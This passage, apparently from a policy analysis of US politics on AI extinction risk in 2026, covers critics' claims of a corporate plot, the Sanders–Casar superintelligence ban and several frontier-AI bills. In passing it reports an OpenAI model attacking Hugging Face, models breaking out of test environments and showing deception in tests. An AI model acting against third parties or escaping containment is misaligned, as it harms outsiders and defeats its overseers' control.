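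On the right, The Daily Wire called the episode "an op" and suspected Democrats and Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture and shut out competitors. It relied partly on the researcher Parker Thayer, who noticed that officers of three advocacy groups had shared Coxon's post within fifteen minutes. All three groups, or their affiliates, had received money on the advice of a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Coxon told Fox News that he hadn't coordinated his resignation with anyone.

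The quick reposts suggest that advocates were ready to amplify a warning like Coxon's, and perhaps that some of them knew it was coming. They are poor evidence that Anthropic arranged the warning. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic but also funds groups that want the government to restrict companies like it, so a shared donor doesn't show whose interests the groups were serving. Still, as with the Horizon fellowships, the shared funding made it easy for opponents to question the advocates' motives.

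The critics also disagreed about what the companies stood to gain. The Daily Wire said Anthropic wanted to stall because it was falling behind OpenAI, while Karpf thought Anthropic was winning. Self-interest doesn't explain much about the warning if critics can cite it whether Anthropic is ahead or behind.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest rebuttal. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. He also lists people who made great personal sacrifices to leave AI companies, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in equity when he quit OpenAI.

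His second argument is that Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei was worried about an arms race and wanted AI organisations to cooperate. Alexander adds that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Even The Daily Wire conceded that a company about to sell shares seemed to be sabotaging itself by announcing that its product might kill everyone.

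One small weakness in Alexander's case is that he presents Christiano as someone who left OpenAI to work on safety, without mentioning that Christiano had joined its board a month before Alexander wrote. But Christiano held his views in the years between leaving and joining the board. Alexander's main point is still sound, because people who have given the same warnings since before they had any money in AI are very unlikely to have invented them to raise a share price.

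Even a sincere executive can ask for rules that suit the company. In October POLITICO published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim edits Transformer, which takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, so this criticism didn't come from a skeptic of the danger. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to believe Amodei about the danger but to get their legislative text from someone else.

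The digital rights group Fight for the Future reached roughly this position. In *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could trust "these self-interested billionaires" but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. Greer saw distrust of the companies as a reason for tougher regulation, and wanted it to deal with both existing and future harm without undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest firms. The group had campaigned against AI in surveillance and war, and now also mentioned a threat to "humanity itself".

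### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar presented their bill on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them to the public. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

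Like Alex Sobel's British bill, this one tries to stop superintelligence before anyone has built it. It bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. These are sensible warning signs, but a ban based on them is very broad. Existing models have shown signs of some of these traits in tests, so if a regulator read the clause strictly, it might cover models that millions of people already use. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

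Sanders warned about threats to democracy and the financial system as well as extinction, and he compared the danger to Chernobyl and to a pandemic. His main argument was that if the industry's leaders admitted they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them continue.

The bill's political backing was narrower than the appeal of its arguments. Sanders is an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Wu (2026), in Semafor's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that they wanted the ban to be a priority for Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress. This made it easier for Republicans to treat the ban as a progressive cause.

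Some advocates were cautious too. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the two sponsors "deserve credit" but that the subject needed "a more measured approach". His group had signed the coalition's letter about existential risk a week earlier, so he was objecting to the request rather than the warning.

### Republican leaders and the president

House Republican leaders showed little urgency. Solender reports that the House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill on data centres. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce his own kill-switch bill, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators didn't expect those bills or Sanders's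 ban to advance. AI bills that weren't about extinction were also delayed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that eleven AI bills had passed through House committees and none had reached the floor.

The Republicans who did act mostly talked about incidents. Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions about the Hugging Face attack and called its conduct "reckless". This fits the Engagious focus groups, in which news of the attack had persuaded conservatives more than executives' warnings had.

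At the United Nations in late September, President Trump rejected international limits on AI, repeating his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" it, and said that whoever won superintelligence would win. He also announced that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. This was awkward for campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, since the president was now using the word for all AI and promising that America would lead in it.

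Trump opposed a treaty and talked about a race, but his administration was more willing to check AI companies than his speech suggested. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December the administration had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. They also describe a Democratic plan to require approval before a model's release as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

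### The bills of late 2026

Hashim and colleagues considered three of the frontier-AI bills that followed to be serious. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
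| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power over release | Commerce Secretary can block it | Developer needs approval first | Government can block it |
| Limits on the pace of development | Regulator can set them | Not directly addressed | Not directly addressed |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so they could catch dangerous systems that were still unreleased. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of their development, so it could forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, as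 OpenAI's did against Hugging Face. The act's greatest weakness is that most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues say the bill is the first to directly address the pace of development. That seems slightly overstated, since Sanders and Casar had already proposed pausing advanced AI outright, but it is the first such bill with a Republican sponsor.

None of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors mentioned extinction when they published an outline in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill would leave room for Utah to set its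 own safeguards. Beyer mentioned the recent incidents and the "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Two months earlier, he had cited cyberattacks and national security to argue for quick action in the House, according to *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (Common Dreams, 2026).

Maloy's reasons would also suit a bill about drugs or bridges, and they resemble the comparison García Martínez makes in her briefings between AI and other dangerous industries. Yet the act contains what people worried about extinction most want from a domestic law, including limits on AI that improves itself. The usual objection to emphasizing concrete harms, that it produces the wrong law, doesn't apply here because the harm was itself a loss of control.

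The extinction warnings may still have helped persuade members to write a strong bill, even though the sponsors then explained it to the public in other terms. Beyer cited the warnings, and Coxon and Amodei had both singled out self-improvement as the thing to slow down.

The revised FRONTIER Act has lost its Republican sponsors. Obernolte sponsored the original, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, was among its five cosponsors. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised to "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", so he was willing to use that phrase himself. He also wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not signed on to it, though Trahan says they are still talking. His absence may have more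 to do with the dispute over preemption than with anything Coxon said.

Before September, the leading bills on loss of control had sponsors from both parties. Only one of the four proposals that came afterwards, counting the Sanders–Casar ban, had sponsors from both. This is some evidence that the warnings made the issue more partisan, but an election was approaching and the new bills were much stricter, which Jacobson and colleagues would expect to make cooperation harder.

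### After the midterms

Democrats will regain control of Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues. Several Democrats had said in September that they would deal with AI if they won. Joe Morelle of New York called it one of the top priorities for the next Congress, and Bill Foster of Illinois was leading the push for a select committee with subpoena power. LaCasse describes House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries as open to the idea, though Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may resist it.

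The result doesn't show that voters wanted an AI law. Foster said AI was consistently among the top issues his constituents raised, but few voters nationally ranked it that high in The Argument's summer poll. Trump remains president and can veto a bill, so a law would probably need Republican support.

Some Republicans are looking for a way to provide it. Moran argued in an essay for Transformer in December that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Amodei has also adjusted his language. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November with principles for legislation, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments choose to do, which is easier for a legislator to act on than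 a 10% chance of extinction.
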